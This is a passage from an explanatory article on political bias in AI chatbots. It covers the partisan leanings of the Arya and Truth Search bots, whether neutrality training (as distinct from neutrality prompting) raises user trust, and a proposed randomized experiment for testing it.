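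A chatbot's partisan label can be unreliable. Brookings tested two chatbots from conservative social networks. Arya, from Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every quiz question, but it changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions when asked each one three times. Truth Search, from Truth Social, cited a handful of conservative outlets but still scored as liberal on economic and social issues, probably because it runs on Perplexity's technology. A user who adjusted for its conservative reputation would therefore adjust in the wrong direction.

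Competition also works only if people compare models. In the fact-checking experiment, most liberals and conservatives picked the bot from their own side when they had a choice. The Berkeley researchers accept some arguments for AI built for advocacy as good ones, but they want at least some widely used models that people on all sides trust. They also note that a mediator with open ties to one side can sometimes settle a conflict, so an openly partisan model might win broad trust too, though nobody in these debates has yet shown that one can.

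### Does neutrality training raise trust?

None of the trust studies described so far changed a model's weights to make it more neutral and then measured how users responded. Feng and colleagues changed weights but did not involve users. OpenAI and Anthropic present neutrality as a way to earn trust, but their published results are scores from AI graders.

The closest evidence comes from prompting models, not training them. Readers trusted answers more after Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to be neutral. In the Berkeley survey, both sides also had similar trust in the balanced answers that GPT-5.4 was told to write. Neutrality training could plausibly help too, but there are several reasons to doubt that the effect would be the same.

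The prompts produced answers that readers could see were balanced, but training for even-handedness doesn't necessarily do that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its responses, because many prompts asked it to argue one side. Ruth and Dale might get equally good essays and never learn that they were treated equally. Equal treatment can raise their trust only if they hear about it from someone they believe, or if it also changes the answers each of them sees.

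Training can also affect conversations that have nothing to do with politics, because it changes the weights the model uses for every answer. A neutrality instruction in an experiment applies only to a few chosen questions. A model trained to hedge on abortion might start to hedge on vaccines or medication, and users could then have good reason to trust it less. But trained behaviour may persist in products that lack the developer's system prompt, so more people would benefit.

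Blind ratings also leave out the company's reputation, which affects how people interpret an announcement of neutrality training. Someone who already distrusts OpenAI may read it as an admission that the old model was biased, or as a concession to the government.

A direct test would compare three copies of one model: one trained for neutrality, one given the same amount of training on unrelated material, and one given only a neutrality prompt. Researchers would check that all three were equally accurate on factual questions, then randomly assign people to use one of them for several weeks. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.1 between two groups.

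They would also have to measure more than stated trust. Suppose some answers gave the wrong number of gun sales that background checks stop. If users of the neutral model accepted both wrong and correct figures more often, the training would have raised their trust without making it better calibrated. Dale could become less likely to check a model's numbers if the model seems fair to him.
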